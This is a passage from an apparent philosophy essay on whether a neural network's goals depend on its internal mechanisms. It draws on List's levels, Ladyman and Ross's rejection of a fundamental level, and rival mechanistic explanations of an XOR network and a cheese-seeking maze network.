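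According to *Extending List's Levels*, by Dewar, Fletcher and Hudetz, List orders levels by supervenience in a way that does not imply there is a lowest level. He requires only that every level supervenes on itself and that, if one level supervenes on a second and the second on a third, the first also supervenes on the third. List treats reduction as a more demanding relation, in which every sentence at one level has an equivalent at another, and he notes that philosophers dispute whether even chemistry reduces to physics in this sense.

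In *Every Thing Must Go* (2007), the philosophers James Ladyman and Don Ross argue that physics gives us no good reason to believe in a fundamental level. They reject the picture of a world built from tiny particles that bump into each other, and develop Dennett's idea of real patterns into a general theory of what exists. On their view, which things exist depends on the scale at which we look. They still hold that a hypothesis in psychology or economics should be rejected if it conflicts with fundamental physics, while physicists need not give up a hypothesis because it conflicts with psychology.

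If Ladyman and Ross are right, a network's activations are not the ultimate base of anything, and neither are the charges in the chip or the particles that carry them. But goals can depend on mechanisms without an ultimate base. Every negative whole number is larger than the one below it, even though there is no smallest. Similarly, a network could have a goal because of its activations, and have those activations because of the charges in the chip, even if the series never ended.

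### What the goal depends on

A harder problem for dependence is that a goal may have several equally good accounts at the level just below it. For example, we can describe Geiger and colleagues' imagined system by its first comparison and final answer, or by its first and second comparisons. Each description is enough to work out the other, as with a circle's area and radius, so we have no more reason to treat one as the basis for the other than the reverse.

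The goal may still depend on what the explanations have in common. "It detects whether exactly one input is 1" is true under every successful explanation of the XOR network, but "it does this by checking whether both inputs are 1" is true under only some of them.

Researchers could similarly disagree about where the cheese-tracking part of the maze network begins and ends. One might count eleven grids, while another might count fewer and include some later units. If both accounts contain something that carries the cheese's position and makes the network more likely to approach it, both support the description "wants the cheese". Researchers can then say that the description is true because of what happens inside the network without choosing between the accounts.

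Other descriptions might be true on one account of a network's internals but false on another, equally good one. Suppose a network had a compact part that stored its goal on the first account but not on the second. It would then pass the strict mechanistic test for goal-directedness only on the first. If no new case and no reasonable restriction on mappings favoured either account, there might be no fact about whether the network has a separate goal. This would be a problem for a follower of Fodor if the network also explicitly represented the goal on only one of the accounts. Someone who requires only that the network responds to cheese and steers towards it could accept both.

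A defender of dependence could avoid choosing between rival explanations by saying that descriptions of a model's goals depend on the whole network. Ayonrinde and Jaburi note that a complete record of the arithmetic from input to output is always available as an explanation. The rival explanations of the XOR network all describe the same weights and activations, so they share that record. But, like the particle story about Putnam's peg, the record mixes the details that matter with many that don't. Mitchell says that a complete model of a phenomenon would be more like a duplicate, and would leave us little better off than studying the thing itself. Anyone with a copy of the maze network already has such a duplicate, and still has to find out which of its features make the network go for the cheese.

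If a network has more than one correct internal explanation, that counts against the claim that a goal depends on one particular circuit or level. The goal may still depend on the mechanism. If all the acceptable explanations support the same goal description, that description can be true because of the organisation they all capture, even if there is no single correct way to divide that organisation into parts.
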